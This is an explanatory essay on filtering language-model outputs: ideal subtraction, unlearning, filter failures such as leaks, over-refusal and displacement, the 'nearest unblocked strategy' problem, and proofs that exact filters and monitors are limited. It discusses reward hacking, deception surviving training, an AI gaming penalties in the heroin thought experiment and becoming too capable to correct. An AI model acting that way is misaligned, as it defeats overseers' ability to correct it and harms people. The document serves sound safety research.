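# Can undesired outputs be subtracted from a neural network without creating new failures?

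## What would it mean to subtract a filter from a model's outputs?

A large language model is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. A chatbot built on it answers questions by drawing continuations at random according to those probabilities. The network learned from an enormous sample of human writing, so the possible continuations include a lot of text that nobody running a public service wants to publish, such as private addresses, copyrighted chapters, and instructions for making weapons.

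One way to deal with undesired outputs is to start with everything the model can produce, mark the unwanted part and subtract it. Developers have tried versions of this at nearly every stage of building and running a model. Critics have long objected that what remains need not be good behaviour and may be full of errors. Part of that dispute depends on what "subtract" means. The word can have an exact meaning here, because a language model defines a probability distribution and there is a standard way to remove part of a distribution.

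### From next tokens to whole texts

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example opening "So long and thanks for". Its illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Suppose the random draw picks "all". The program appends it and runs the network again on the longer text, which gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability that the text continues with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

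Whole texts work the same way. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, write the probability of a text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the tokens before it:

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here y is the text, y₁ to yₙ are its tokens, and the bar means "given". The text ends with a special end-of-text token. When a user types a prompt, every factor also depends on it, so p(y) below always means the probability of y as a response to one particular prompt.

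The output space is the set of all texts a model can produce, each with the probability the model gives it for that prompt. Baptista and colleagues estimate that a typical vocabulary has on the order of ten thousand tokens and a text of several paragraphs has on the order of a hundred, which makes about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts of that length. Nearly all of them are gibberish with almost no probability. The probabilities should add up to 1, although *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives examples of next-token rules for which the probabilities of all finite texts add up to less than 1. Cutting every answer off at a maximum length avoids this problem, and the arithmetic below assumes a total of 1.

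### Ideal subtraction

Suppose a policy forbids a set of outputs, B. The probability of B, written p(B), is the sum of the probabilities of the texts in it. A filter is any procedure that blocks, replaces or makes unlikely the outputs it classes as forbidden. An exact filter blocks all of B and passes everything else. We assume for now that an exact filter exists, without claiming that anyone can build one.

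Excluding B is trivial if nothing else matters. A program that answers every prompt with the same harmless sentence never breaks the policy. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, therefore add a second demand, that the new distribution distort the old one as little as possible, and derive what they call the gold model. Call it ideal subtraction. Every output in B gets probability 0, and every other output y gets

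q(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(B))

Once the filter removes the outputs in B, the probabilities of the outputs the model can still produce add up to 1 − p(B). Dividing each of them by 1 − p(B) makes them add up to 1 again.

The probability of every permitted output grows by the same factor, so the odds between any two of them don't change. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the original model makes the sentence that potatoes were first cultivated in South America 100 times as likely as the same sentence about Africa. If the policy permits both, the first is still 100 times as likely after the filter is subtracted.

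"As little as possible" needs a measure, and the one Kim and colleagues use is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. To compare a new distribution q with an old one p, take for each text the logarithm of the ratio q(y)/p(y), then average over texts drawn from q:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) )

The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Under ideal subtraction, the ratio is 1/(1 − p(B)) for every text that can still occur, so the size of the change, which is the average logarithm of that ratio, is −ln(1 − p(B)).

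The proof that no smaller change will do takes only a few lines. Let r be any rival distribution that also gives B zero probability. For each text that r can produce, ln(r/p) = ln(r/q) + ln(q/p), and the last term is always −ln(1 − p(B)). Averaging over texts drawn from r gives

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) − ln(1 − p(B))

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is 0 only when r is q. Every other r therefore departs further from the original model than q does.

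This result depends on the choice of measure and on its direction. In the other direction, KL(p‖q) is infinite whenever B has any probability under p, because p can produce texts to which q gives zero probability. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) reports the same obstacle for hard constraints in general. Total variation, another common measure, counts only how much probability has to move. By that measure, moving all of p(B) onto a single polite refusal changes the model by the same amount as ideal subtraction, although it distorts the odds between the refusal and every other permitted answer.

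### A light filter and a heavy one

Given an exact filter, rejection sampling is a simple way to carry out ideal subtraction. We draw a complete text from the model, discard it if it is forbidden, and repeat until we get a permitted one. The accepted texts follow the distribution q exactly, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that there is no guarantee on how many draws this will take. On average, it takes 1/(1 − p(B)) draws.

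If B holds 5% of the probability, each permitted text becomes about 1.05 times as likely as before, the change is 0.05 nats, and sampling takes 1.05 draws on average. A user would hardly notice the difference. If B holds 95%, each permitted text becomes 20 times as likely, the change is 3.0 nats, and sampling takes 20 draws on average, though about one time in 22 the first sixty draws would all fail.

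Kim and colleagues tested two stricter filters on small models. In the first, Gemma-2B wrote 30 tokens, and any text without the word "amazing" counted as forbidden. In the second, a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories received a gloomy opening and had to finish with a sentence that an automatic scorer rated highly positive.

| Case | Share of B | Size of the change | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|
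| Light filter | 5% | 0.05 nats | 1.05 |
| Heavy filter | 95% | 3.0 nats | 20 |
| Story with a happy ending | 99.5% | 5.3 nats | 200 |
| Text containing "amazing" | 99.77% | 6.1 nats | 435 |

The probability of a blocked output, p(B), depends on the prompt. Most of what a chatbot produces in a day breaks no policy, and for a bread recipe request p(B) is close to 0. But when a user directly asks for something forbidden, a model trained only to continue text plausibly may put most of its probability on complying. The filter therefore removes the most probability on the prompts it was installed to handle.

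In the 95% case, every answer after ideal subtraction comes from the 5% of probability that the model had left for everything else. The formula for ideal subtraction contains p and B but no term for quality, so it doesn't favor good answers within that 5%. Suppose that for some prompt, forbidden answers hold 95% of the probability, incoherent or false answers 4%, and sensible permitted answers 1%. After ideal subtraction, four in five answers are incoherent or false. If the last two figures were swapped, four in five would be sensible. Kim and colleagues rightly count it as an advantage that subtraction preserves the relative odds of permitted answers, since the model's knowledge about permitted matters comes through undistorted. But this also preserves any preference the model had for bad permitted answers over good ones.

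### Where a developer can intervene

The earliest place to apply a filter is the training data. Baptista and colleagues note that the makers of several commercial models remove harmful material, duplicates and copyrighted content from the web text they collect. This subtracts from what the model learns, so it affects the model's outputs only indirectly.

Developers can also change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. They can train a finished model further so that it declines certain requests (refusal training) or behaves as if it had never learned certain material (unlearning). Kim and colleagues point out that standard further training never pushes a token's probability to exactly zero, so it can greatly reduce p(B) but not exclude B.

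A third place to intervene is the network's internal activity. As the network processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, a hidden representation of the text so far. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes a technique that splits these lists into separate features, finds the features that are active on unwanted material but not on other text, and sets them to a negative value while the model runs.

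Developers can also intervene when the program selects a token. The most literal subtraction in the survey by Ren and colleagues works this way. Developers train a small assistant model to memorise the unwanted material, and at each step the program subtracts a multiple of the assistant's token scores from the main model's. This sharply lowers the scores of tokens that both models favour, but changes little where the assistant has no preference. Such interventions work one token at a time, and simply blocking forbidden tokens as they come up does not generally produce ideal subtraction.

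Last, a developer can leave the model unchanged and put a separate filter around it. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a guard model checks each prompt and each response, and each check requires an extra run of the guard. This is the best option for anyone who can see only a model's inputs and outputs, though the guard has no access to the model's internal computation. Because the guard checks complete texts, it is well suited to rejection sampling, which discards a blocked response and draws another. If a service instead shows a stock refusal without drawing again, all the blocked probability moves to the refusal.

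### Four ways to fail

Real filters are inexact, and many change more than intended. Four kinds of failure need separate names because fixing one can make another worse.

A leak is a forbidden output that gets through the filter. Kim and colleagues concede that their method, which guarantees that every output passes the filter, will still produce undesirable text if the filter misjudges it. Rescaling makes leaks more likely. Suppose a filter blocks outputs that account for 95% of the model's probability but misses forbidden texts that account for 0.1%. Rescaling multiplies the probability of everything that passes by twenty, so the forbidden texts then make up 2% of all answers.

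Over-blocking occurs when a filter removes permitted outputs that it wrongly classifies as forbidden. When the model itself declines to answer, this is usually called over-refusal. Ren and colleagues report a clear case from unlearning. When a prompt contains both a question about the "forgotten" material and an ordinary question, the model can fail to answer the ordinary one as well.

Displacement occurs when a blocked output is replaced by a similar one that the filter does not cover. Suppose one wording of a dangerous recipe has 60% of the probability, paraphrases of it have 30%, and everything else has 10%. A filter that blocks only the first wording raises the paraphrases from 30% to 75%. If the policy forbids the paraphrases, they are also leaks. If the policy omits them by mistake, even a filter that matched the policy exactly would let them through.

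Collateral damage is a loss of ability or a change in behaviour outside the filter's target. A separate filter that only reads and blocks cannot reduce the model's abilities, because it leaves the network unchanged. Changes to the weights can reduce them, and the damage accumulates. Ren and colleagues calculate that if each unlearning request reduces a model's general usefulness by 3%, twenty successive requests reduce it by up to 45%, and they add that the loss per request is often well above 3%.

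### Suppression and removal

Ideal subtraction changes only a model's outputs. A perfect filter blocks every undesired output but leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model keeps the ability to produce those outputs, so this is suppression rather than removal, which would eliminate the ability.

Unlearning has a different target from subtraction. Ren and colleagues define it as the model that would have resulted from training without the unwanted data. That model might still give a forbidden text some probability, having pieced it together from other things it learned, and its relative probabilities for permitted outputs are not guaranteed to match the original model's. Retraining removes what the data taught, whereas ideal subtraction leaves that knowledge in place but satisfies the policy exactly.

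A method meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it. Gradient ascent, the best-known attempt at removal, runs training in reverse on the unwanted examples so that the model gets worse at reproducing them. Ren and colleagues collect evidence that it mostly suppresses knowledge. A little further training on harmless, related material can bring the lost knowledge back. Experiments on invented facts about fictional authors also suggest suppression. After unlearning, the network's hidden representations of "forgotten" questions form a cluster far from those of comparable questions the model had never seen. If the knowledge were gone, we would expect the two groups to look alike. The network apparently still recognises the forgotten material, which triggers its failure to answer.

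Whether suppression is enough depends on the purpose. A person with a legal right to have their data erased may be entitled to its removal from the model. If the aim is to stop a service from showing harmful instructions, Ren and colleagues think suppression can be enough, as long as it holds under the conditions in which people will use the model. That is much harder to achieve once the weights are public, because anyone can then train the model further.

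## Why might what remains be full of bugs?

Ideal subtraction requires an exact description of the forbidden set. The usual objection to filters starts from the premise that nobody can supply one.

1. To exclude undesired outputs, a developer has to describe them with rules, labelled examples or a trained judge.
2. Undesired outputs are easy to name but have an intricate shape in the output space, so any description people can supply is wrong in many places along the edge.
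3. Whatever made an undesired output likely or attractive is still there after the exclusion, and it also favours outputs that resemble the excluded one.
4. Desired and undesired outputs draw on much of the same knowledge, so a cut deep enough to remove the bad ones damages the good ones.
5. What remains is therefore full of errors, many of them just outside the filter's edge.

People often conflate premises 2, 3 and 4, though they apply to different systems and have different rebuttals. The boundary version of the objection depends on the edge between good and bad outputs being intricate. The pressure version depends on something still favouring outputs close to a blocked one, and the entanglement version depends on what good and bad outputs share.

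It is unclear who first described good behaviour as a space of outputs minus whatever a filter removes. *Nearest unblocked strategy* presents a similar picture when it warns against letting an AI operate in the space of "all conceivable policies minus a set of blacklisted categories". It is an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). Much of Arbital's material came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on the subject. *The Geometry of Alignment* (2026), a podcast essay, explicitly discusses subtracting behaviour from a neural network and denies that anyone can do it.

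### An edge too intricate to draw

Arbital's example for the boundary version is the word "poisonous". In ordinary speech, it ranks substances from safe to deadly. In terms of molecular biology, the non-poisonous molecules occupy a very irregular region of a very high-dimensional space, an irregularity that the single word hides. "Harmful" and "low-value" hide even more irregularity. If a system already had a complete concept of low value, one instruction to avoid it would be enough, but Yudkowsky holds that human values are too complex for a short list of labelled examples to convey such a concept.

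Neural networks routinely learn complicated things from data, so a complicated boundary isn't necessarily wrong. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay from 2024, points out that image generators include nostrils when they draw faces, and that language models put English adjectives in the right order although no programmer wrote down the rule. The boundary version therefore also needs the claim that learned boundaries go wrong in places ordinary testing doesn't reach. Yudkowsky made that claim in a 2018 exchange with Paul Christiano, a more optimistic alignment researcher. Yudkowsky expected learned functions to have "weird squiggles", meaning inputs that look typical but on which the function departs from the intended answer. He also doubted that any realistic increase in computing power would remove them.

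Image classifiers, which are networks that label pictures, have squiggles. Training calculates how the network's error changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Applying the same calculation to a picture's pixels shows how to change them to increase the error. A change too small for a person to notice can make the classifier confidently wrong.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which a network almost always classified points correctly despite having a badly misplaced boundary. They trained the network on a million points from two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, to tell which sphere each point came from. It made no errors on 10 million samples. But its boundary was an ellipsoid, and most of the axes ended inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so the network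 would misclassify points in the directions of those axes.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Let a classifier compute

S = w₁x₁² + w₂x₂² + … + wₙxₙ²

from a point's coordinates x and a set of weights w, and answer "inner" whenever S is below 1. Suppose there are 500 coordinates, half with weight 1.1 and half with weight 0.5. A random point has its length spread over all the coordinates, so S comes out close to the average weight, 0.8, times the squared radius. That is about 0.8 for inner points and 1.35 for outer ones, and the classifier gets both right. But an inner point that lies exactly along an axis with weight 1.1 has S = 1.1, and the classifier calls it outer. An outer point along an axis with weight 0.5 has S = 0.5 × 1.69, or about 0.85, and the classifier calls it inner. Every one of the 500 axes is wrong for one sphere or the other, and random testing would practically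 never find out.

Christiano's guess in 2018 was that a network needs more capacity and more data to get every slightly altered picture right than to get most pictures right, but that with enough of both, training against such alterations would probably work. The method he had in mind, adversarial training, solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's parameters, x for a picture, y for its correct label, L for the error, and δ for any alteration up to a fixed size. For each picture, the inner step looks for the most damaging alteration and the outer step trains the network to withstand it.

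The results that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* collects mostly favour Christiano. After Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits this way, the alterations that still fooled it began to make sense to people, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. Guy Gaziv and colleagues altered photographs by a distance of up to 30, where two typical photographs differ by about 130. The alterations that changed their hardened networks' answers also changed the answers of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random alterations of the same size had no effect on people. The essay tentatively concludes that ironing out the squiggles may be feasible, but notes that Madry's networks remained open to other kinds of attack. These results all concern small changes to pictures, and it is much harder to say which changes to text or plans of action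 should leave the answer unchanged.

People also disagree about why we should expect squiggles at all. One common argument is that an astronomical number of functions fit any finite set of examples, and most of them behave strangely on other inputs. Critics reply that training doesn't pick a function at random but tends to find a simple one, because many settings of a network's parameters compute the same simple function. On this view, the problem is choosing the data, since developers may not know which examples imply the boundary they want.

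What is simple for a network may not make sense to a person. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a model only on doctored pictures, such as birds altered until a classifier classified them as bicycles, and the model then did well on ordinary pictures. The alterations evidently carried real information that people don't use. The reply therefore doesn't remove the problem, but if errors come from gaps in the data, developers should expect them to be regular enough to look for.

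A system that only samples text will rarely hit a rare error by chance, so *Ironing Out the Squiggles* locates the danger in using a nearly perfect judge to drive an enormous search. Rejection sampling is a mild form of this search, because when a prompt keeps producing forbidden drafts, the filter has many chances to miss one. If a filter rejects 99 drafts in a row and accepts the hundredth, there is reason to suspect a mistake. A developer can make the filter stricter as rejections accumulate, but it will then block more acceptable drafts too.

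Even a rule that perfectly separates forbidden outputs from allowed ones leaves poor outputs among those it allows. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, once tried to make GPT-Neo, an early language model, continue stories so that nobody got hurt. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* gives the example of a villain who raises his gun and fires. The model might have the hero dodge just in time, but it could also satisfy the rule by writing that nothing happened or that it was all a dream, which would ruin the story.

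### When something still favours the blocked option

The pressure version concerns systems that search for ways to reach a goal. When somebody forbids such a system's best option, it tends to choose the most similar option that is still allowed. Yudkowsky calls this problem "nearest unblocked strategy".

Arbital illustrates this problem with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. More computing power lets it consider more options, and it plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty of 100 points for giving people heroin, so the AI switches to cocaine. They penalise the other prohibited drugs, and it starts researching a new drug that isn't on the list. They manage to define a category that covers forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug, and the AI plans to build a separate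 machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty it goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems to be fixed. Later, when the AI has become too capable for the programmers to edit against its will, it finds the option of altering human brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

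Each round has the same structure. The AI picks the option x with the highest score U(x), and the programmers subtract a penalty P(x) that applies to the options they have thought of:

Uᵢ₊₁(x) = Uᵢ(x) − Pᵢ(x)

If heroin scores 90, cocaine 89 and jokes 10, a penalty of 100 on heroin moves it to last place but leaves cocaine 79 points ahead of jokes.

A sampler behaves differently. Suppose a model proposes plans involving heroin, cocaine and a new drug with a probability of 1% each, and harmless errands the other 97% of the time. Ideal subtraction of the heroin plan raises the probability of every other plan by the same factor, 1/0.99, so the combined probability of the two remaining drug plans rises from 2% to about 2.02%. Paraphrases of a blocked recipe can make up most of a sampler's answers only if they already held most of the remaining probability.

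Now suppose the program draws 100 plans and carries out the one that scores highest for happiness, with every drug plan scoring above every errand. It carries out a drug plan 95% of the time without a filter, and still does so 87% of the time with heroin perfectly blocked. So the pressure version mostly doesn't apply to a system that only samples text, but it applies more as somebody selects the system's outputs for results, whether by picking the best of many drafts, training it on rewards, or running it as an agent that keeps trying until a task succeeds.

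Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem. First, the system has to be conducting a search, so that whatever promoted the blocked option can promote a similar one. A bad early chess program that kept throwing its queen to the right edge of the board might, if forbidden, throw it to the left edge for the same strange reason. Second, the domain has to be rich. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can check every square and be sure that none works almost like the centre without counting as the centre, but nobody can check every chemical that works almost like heroin. Third, the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they value. Chess is too rich for humans to analyse fully, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches because winning is exactly defined.

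In a naval war game tournament in the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko used warships as fuel tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones at the rear. The organisers changed the rules to slow the exchange. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they closed, including one that let a damaged ship sink itself to avoid slowing the fleet.

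*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares companies finding legal ways to avoid tax with reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its stated goal in a way its designers didn't intend. The paper describes reward hacking as common and attributes it to maximising an imperfectly specified goal. This supports the general idea that optimisation can exploit gaps in a specification, but it doesn't show that banning one behaviour in a trained model reliably brings out the most similar remaining one, which would need to be tested separately.

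Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares applied the argument to deception in *Deep Deceptiveness*. Suppose developers train an AI against every hint of deceptive thinking. If deceiving them would still advance its objectives, a general problem-solver is good at exploiting that kind of fact, and reasoning steps that each look innocent can combine into a deceptive plan. One answer is that a capable system could treat deceiving people as a bad consequence in its own right and avoid it as it does other bad consequences. That would work if the system aimed to avoid deception, but not if developers had only trained away the visible signs.

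Alignment writers call a problem patch-resistant if they think simple fixes will only make it reappear somewhere else. A problem can be patch-resistant given current knowledge and still be solvable. Someone might believe, for instance, that an AI that fully understood human values would escape the heroin sequence, but that nobody yet knows how to build one.

In the comments on the Arbital entry, Christiano largely agreed. Maximising an explicit goal while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties looked doomed to him, so he expected reasonable people to mostly explore other designs, and he read the argument as a case against one way of building AI. Yudkowsky answered that they might disagree about whether advanced systems will maximise anything over a rich space of options. He expected that they would, eventually including "approval agents", a design of Christiano's that he thought would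 turn out to maximise once someone worked out the details. Christiano's point seems right about anyone who sets out to write a list of penalties. It is less reassuring about a developer who trains a system on rewards and then fixes each bad behaviour as it appears, because that can amount to maximising a goal with ad hoc penalties.

The heroin sequence also assumes that every gain in capability reopens the problem. Christiano questioned this in the 2018 exchange by comparing alignment to a cryptography library. Getting the library to work takes effort, as do the first few attempts to scale it up, but after that people can keep their messages secret as computers get faster by running the same algorithms with larger security parameters. He put the chance that alignment is like this at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky was over 90% confident that it isn't. He also thought there was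 a significant chance that alignment would need continual ad hoc work. The analogy describes what success would look like, but is weaker evidence that success is likely, because cryptographers can state exactly what an attacker must not learn.

A system might learn the pattern behind its patches, but the pattern it learns may not be the intended one. Imagine a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one, then a red one. A better robot would infer from the first few bans that it shouldn't break vases. This is plausible because even the ban on white vases requires some generalising, across rooms and lighting. Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But if people reward the robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest explanation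 of everything it has experienced. The owner would also want a rule against imprisoning small children but never thought to mention it, and inferring that rule from bans on breaking vases would take much more generalising.

Another reply treats patching as debugging. People who tell stories like the heroin sequence usually find a loophole in each new constraint and stop there, seldom asking whether the loopholes are getting harder to use. If a goal with no constraints had a 99% chance of leading to catastrophe, and successive constraints lowered that to 90% and then 80%, it would make sense to keep adding constraints. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to seize all the matter it can reach. One told to make at most a million, for under $10,000, within a year and without causing any deaths, has much less to gain from doing so.

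Limits like these are better than a ban on cocaine because they weaken the search itself, so nobody has to foresee the bad option. In the example of the 100 plans, cutting the search to five lowers the chance of a drug plan from 87% to about 10%, a much larger drop than blocking heroin produced. But the limits also make the system less useful. A system that looks only one minute ahead won't be good at long-term planning, and developers who want long-term planning will be tempted to relax the limit. The debugging argument also depends on each constraint adding difficulty faster than new models add ability, and the illustrative percentages can't show whether that happens.

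### What good and bad outputs share

In the entanglement version of the argument, what developers want to exclude is tied to things worth keeping. This version doesn't depend on an imprecise boundary or a search. One thing may cause the other or form part of it, as wires form part of a computer. Both may serve the same purpose or work in the same way, so that understanding one helps with understanding the other. Skills also carry over, so a system that gets better at reasoning about permitted chemistry gets better at reasoning about forbidden chemistry too. And a developer who wants a system to stay off a topic must specify that topic, which may mean building a detector that represents it in detail.

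*The Geometry of Alignment* applies this to how networks store meaning. Language models represent words and ideas as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and similar contexts produce similar vectors. "Good" and "bad" fit into many of the same sentences, so their vectors are close together, and the essay says the same of "helpful" and "harmful". A layer also holds far more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The essay concludes that no region of the network contains only the unwanted knowledge, and that training a model not to do something bypasses the ability without removing it. It also concludes that developers can only orient models towards behaviour they want.

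The essay's premises are reasonable, though it mostly reports other people's research, and its conclusion goes too far. Two vectors can lie close together and still be easy to tell apart. The filter for happy endings that Kim and colleagues tested relied on a scorer that separates positive sentences from negative ones, the sort of pair the essay calls entangled. The essay also concludes that behaviour can't be subtracted because knowledge is hard to cut out of the weights, but a filter around the model subtracts outputs without changing the weights. If everything in the network is connected, adding behaviour has the same problem, because training towards honesty also changes parameters that other abilities use.

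The narrower claim about weights could be tested by training a network to recognise many kinds of image while penalising it whenever a second network can use its internal activity to tell two chosen categories apart. If the knowledge were separable, the network would do as well as ever on all other images and would need a lot of retraining to distinguish the two categories again. If it were entangled, the network would relearn the distinction quickly, because most of what it needs would still be there for other purposes. The quick recovery of "forgotten" material that Ren and colleagues describe fits entanglement, but it would also occur if unlearning had left the knowledge untouched.

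Entanglement can therefore affect any model whose weights or internal activity a developer changes, including one that only samples text. It matters for a filter outside the model only when the same text has two uses, such as an explanation of a security flaw that can help both a defender and an attacker. A more accurate filter still couldn't separate the two uses, so the people who set its policy have to decide whether the text is worth its risks.

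### Listing what is allowed

Yudkowsky prefers whitelisting strategies to blacklisting bad ones. Arbital recommends that an AI operate within conservative categories of strategies that people have actively approved. Mathematically, a whitelist is still a subtraction, because it removes everything outside the approved set. This includes options nobody thought of, which a blacklist would let through. An AI restricted to filing, jokes and garbage could not have moved on to altering brains, however capable it became, as long as the restriction held.

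*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* proposes a related approach, in which training specifies the system's goals much more strongly so that optimisation has no gaps to exploit. Developers want to avoid being deceived, and a process that only penalises deceptive thoughts is too loosely tied to that aim. Stronger specification would answer the pressure version directly if anyone could do it, but it requires a precise statement of human wishes, which people can't give according to the boundary version.

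Whitelists also have the boundary problem. Nobody can list every acceptable answer a chatbot might give, so a developer has to approve categories of answers, and some answers will fall near the boundaries. A cautious developer can draw the boundaries tightly, which blocks more acceptable answers but lets fewer unacceptable ones through. That tradeoff suits a machine with a narrow job but not a general assistant.

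A single broad permission can also make the whole list ineffective. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers an AI agent that may use only pre-approved tools. If one of them is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever program it receives as data, and the list is otherwise powerful enough, the agent can still carry out a dangerous computation using only approved tools. The danger then lies in the data given to the interpreter, and the paper argues that checking this data is impossible in general, just as checking programs is.

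## Can any filter recognise exactly what is undesired?

The claim that nobody can check an interpreter's data in general goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every other program, whether that program will finish or run forever. Several groups of researchers have used this result about the halting problem, or related results, to ask whether an exact filter could exist even if its builders had unlimited skill and money.

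### When an exact filter exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long give the most general answer in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026). They treat a language model as a program that turns a prompt and a series of random choices into a text. The model is full if every finite text is a possible output for some prompt and some random choices. A filter is a program that reads a prompt and a text and always returns a verdict. It is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Either property is easy to achieve alone, by blocking everything or passing everything.

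A policy is decidable if there is an algorithm that takes any text, always finishes, and correctly determines whether the policy forbids it. The theorem is that a full model has an exact filter if and only if the policy is decidable.

If an algorithm decides the policy, it can serve as the filter. Conversely, given an exact filter, one can decide whether the policy forbids a text w. One can try all prompts and random choices in a fixed order until the model produces w, which must happen eventually because the model is full. The filter's output for w and that prompt is then the answer. The search could be impractically long, but decidability doesn't depend on running time. Therefore, if no algorithm decides the policy, no exact filter exists.

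Every filter for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only finitely many, its builders could add a list of exceptions and make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A sound filter has no leaks, so it must block infinitely many permitted outputs, while a permissive filter leaks infinitely many forbidden ones. The previous section's complaint about endless patches is therefore literally true of undecidable policies, even when nothing is searching for a way around the filter.

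Randomising the filter doesn't help. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy, any randomised filter misclassifies some output at least half the time. They also prove that if the forbidden set is infinite, no algorithm can always determine from a filter's code whether the filter is sound.

### Banned phrases and harmful programs

Whether this matters depends on which policies are undecidable. A list of banned phrases is decidable, because a very simple machine can detect any phrase on the list by reading the text once. It can also take some context into account, for example by banning a word unless a particular word comes straight after it.

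Suppose the policy forbids any program that would do harm when run. For any program e, we can write a new program that first runs e without doing anything visible and then, if e finishes, deletes a hospital's records. The new program is harmful exactly when e finishes. A filter that could recognise every harmful program and pass every harmless one would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such filter exists.

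Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. Amer and colleagues restate his theorem for the actions a program takes while it runs, because a program can do damage without finishing or returning a result. Restricting the programs can make the policy decidable. If every program the model writes is guaranteed to stop within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text, a filter can run it in isolation and check what it does.

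It can be hard to guess whether a policy is decidable. A policy that forbids all false statements about adding whole numbers, and no true ones, is decidable. If the statements can also involve multiplication, the policy is undecidable, which follows from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

A policy against texts that lead a reader to do harm is undecidable if the reader can carry out any program exactly, with no limit on time or memory. People can't do this, and Amer and colleagues say they have not proved a theorem about persuasion.

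Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already applied Rice's theorem to filters. They distinguish semantic censorship, which judges what an output means, from syntactic censorship, which judges its form. Semantic censorship, they show, can be undecidable when outputs describe programs. They also point out that a filter that judges each output separately will miss a forbidden output assembled from several permitted ones. They conclude that censorship is a computer security problem that better machine learning won't solve. The later conference version, *Position* (2024), proposes syntactic censorship as a way to obtain guarantees.

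Syntactic rules can be guaranteed to hold, but people rarely want them for their own sake. Even a perfectly enforced ban on a phrase does not prevent displacement, in which the model replaces the phrase with another undesired one.

### Stopping actions instead of judging text

A monitor is a program that watches another program run and can stop it before its next action. It can be exact in a case where no filter can. Suppose the forbidden action is sending data to an outside address. A filter that reads the program's code has to predict whether the program will ever do this. A monitor stops the program only when it is about to send data, so it never stops a program that would never have sent any.

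Blocking harmful actions with a monitor requires a list of those actions and a monitor that can detect and stop every action. If those conditions hold, the monitor also handles part of the interpreter problem. Nobody needs to work out what the interpreter's data would make it do, because the monitor can block the listed actions when the interpreter attempts them.

The advantage disappears when the harm lies in the content of a text the program delivers. For example, whether writing a file is harmful may depend entirely on what the file contains. The monitor then has to check the text before letting it through, just as a filter does, and Amer and colleagues prove that it cannot be exact if the policy on texts is undecidable. Monitoring therefore offers little for a chatbot that only answers questions, since all it does is deliver text, but much more for an agent that moves money or runs commands.

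### What a length limit changes

Real systems cut answers off at a maximum length, so they aren't full. They have a finite number of possible outputs, so a table listing the correct verdict for every text would be an exact filter for any policy. But Baptista and colleagues estimate that there are roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts of a few paragraphs, so nobody could store that table.

No general method could fill in the table either. If an algorithm could return the correct table for any length limit, we could decide whether any text is forbidden by looking it up in the table for its length, which is impossible when the policy is undecidable. An exact filter therefore exists once length is limited, but no general method can find it. Amer and colleagues add that this doesn't show that an exact filter for a particular system would be unavailable, or even that it would take a lot of resources.

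Apart from the length limit, fullness is an ordinary assumption. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that language models commonly give every string some positive probability, which already implies that they will sometimes produce false ones. The impossibility proof also needs less than fullness, because it only requires that the model can write the family of programs used in the proof.

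### Filters with limited computing power

An exact filter is of little use if it can't run in a reasonable time. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that some models have no efficient filter if certain cryptographic methods are secure, as most cryptographers believe.

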